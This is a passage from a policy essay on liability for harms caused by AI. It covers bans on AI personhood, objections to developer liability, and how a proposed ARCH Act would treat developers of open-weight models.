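In the US, Idaho ruled out AI personhood in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but more than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and by 2020 the Parliament had decided that AI did not need legal personality. Both of the Future of Life Institute's model bills would also deny AI models legal personhood and stop firms from arguing that a model acted on its own. These rules keep firms from shifting liability onto their AI, but they do not give the victim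 of an ownerless agent anyone to sue.

### The industry's objections and open-weight models

Critics of developer liability say it would slow a useful technology. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that two of Hawley's bills, including the AI LEAD Act, would set back American AI and the economy. Bexis (2025) criticises the AI LEAD Act for relying on findings that seem to reflect chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet found anyone liable. Waiting for courts is sensible if they will eventually decide, but a decision could take a very long time if companies keep settling.

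The complaint also has an economic version. A model that helps a doctor find a cancer early is worth far more to the patient than the fee its developer receives. If developers had to pay for all the harm their models did but earned only a small part of the benefit, they might withhold models that do more good than harm. This is a real drawback, but subsidising useful models would be a better response to it than leaving the shopper to pay her own medical bills.

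The objection is more persuasive for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run and modify the model. The developer usually cannot see who is using the model or for what, and cannot repair or switch off the copies. It often charges nothing, so it cannot spread the losses among customers by raising prices. If it had to pay for every harm, it might well stop publishing weights. Small firms and researchers who depend on them would then have to buy access from a few large companies.

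The ARCH Act deals with this by making such a developer liable only for catastrophic harm that was reasonably foreseeable, for five years after release. The liability would also cover harm from modified versions. Its defenders can argue that the developer chose to give up control, knowing it could never take the weights back, and could have tested the model first. This is the tracing argument again, and it is fairly strong when the danger is in the model itself.

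The case for making the developer of an open-weight model pay is weak in the spoiled cheese example. If the logistics agent had used such a model, the agent's vendor could still have added a temperature check for $1,000, while the model's developer might never have known that the agent existed. The case is stronger for a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, because the person who misuses it does not want to prevent the harm and could never pay for it. The developer's decision to publish the model may be the last chance anyone has to prevent the harm at reasonable cost.
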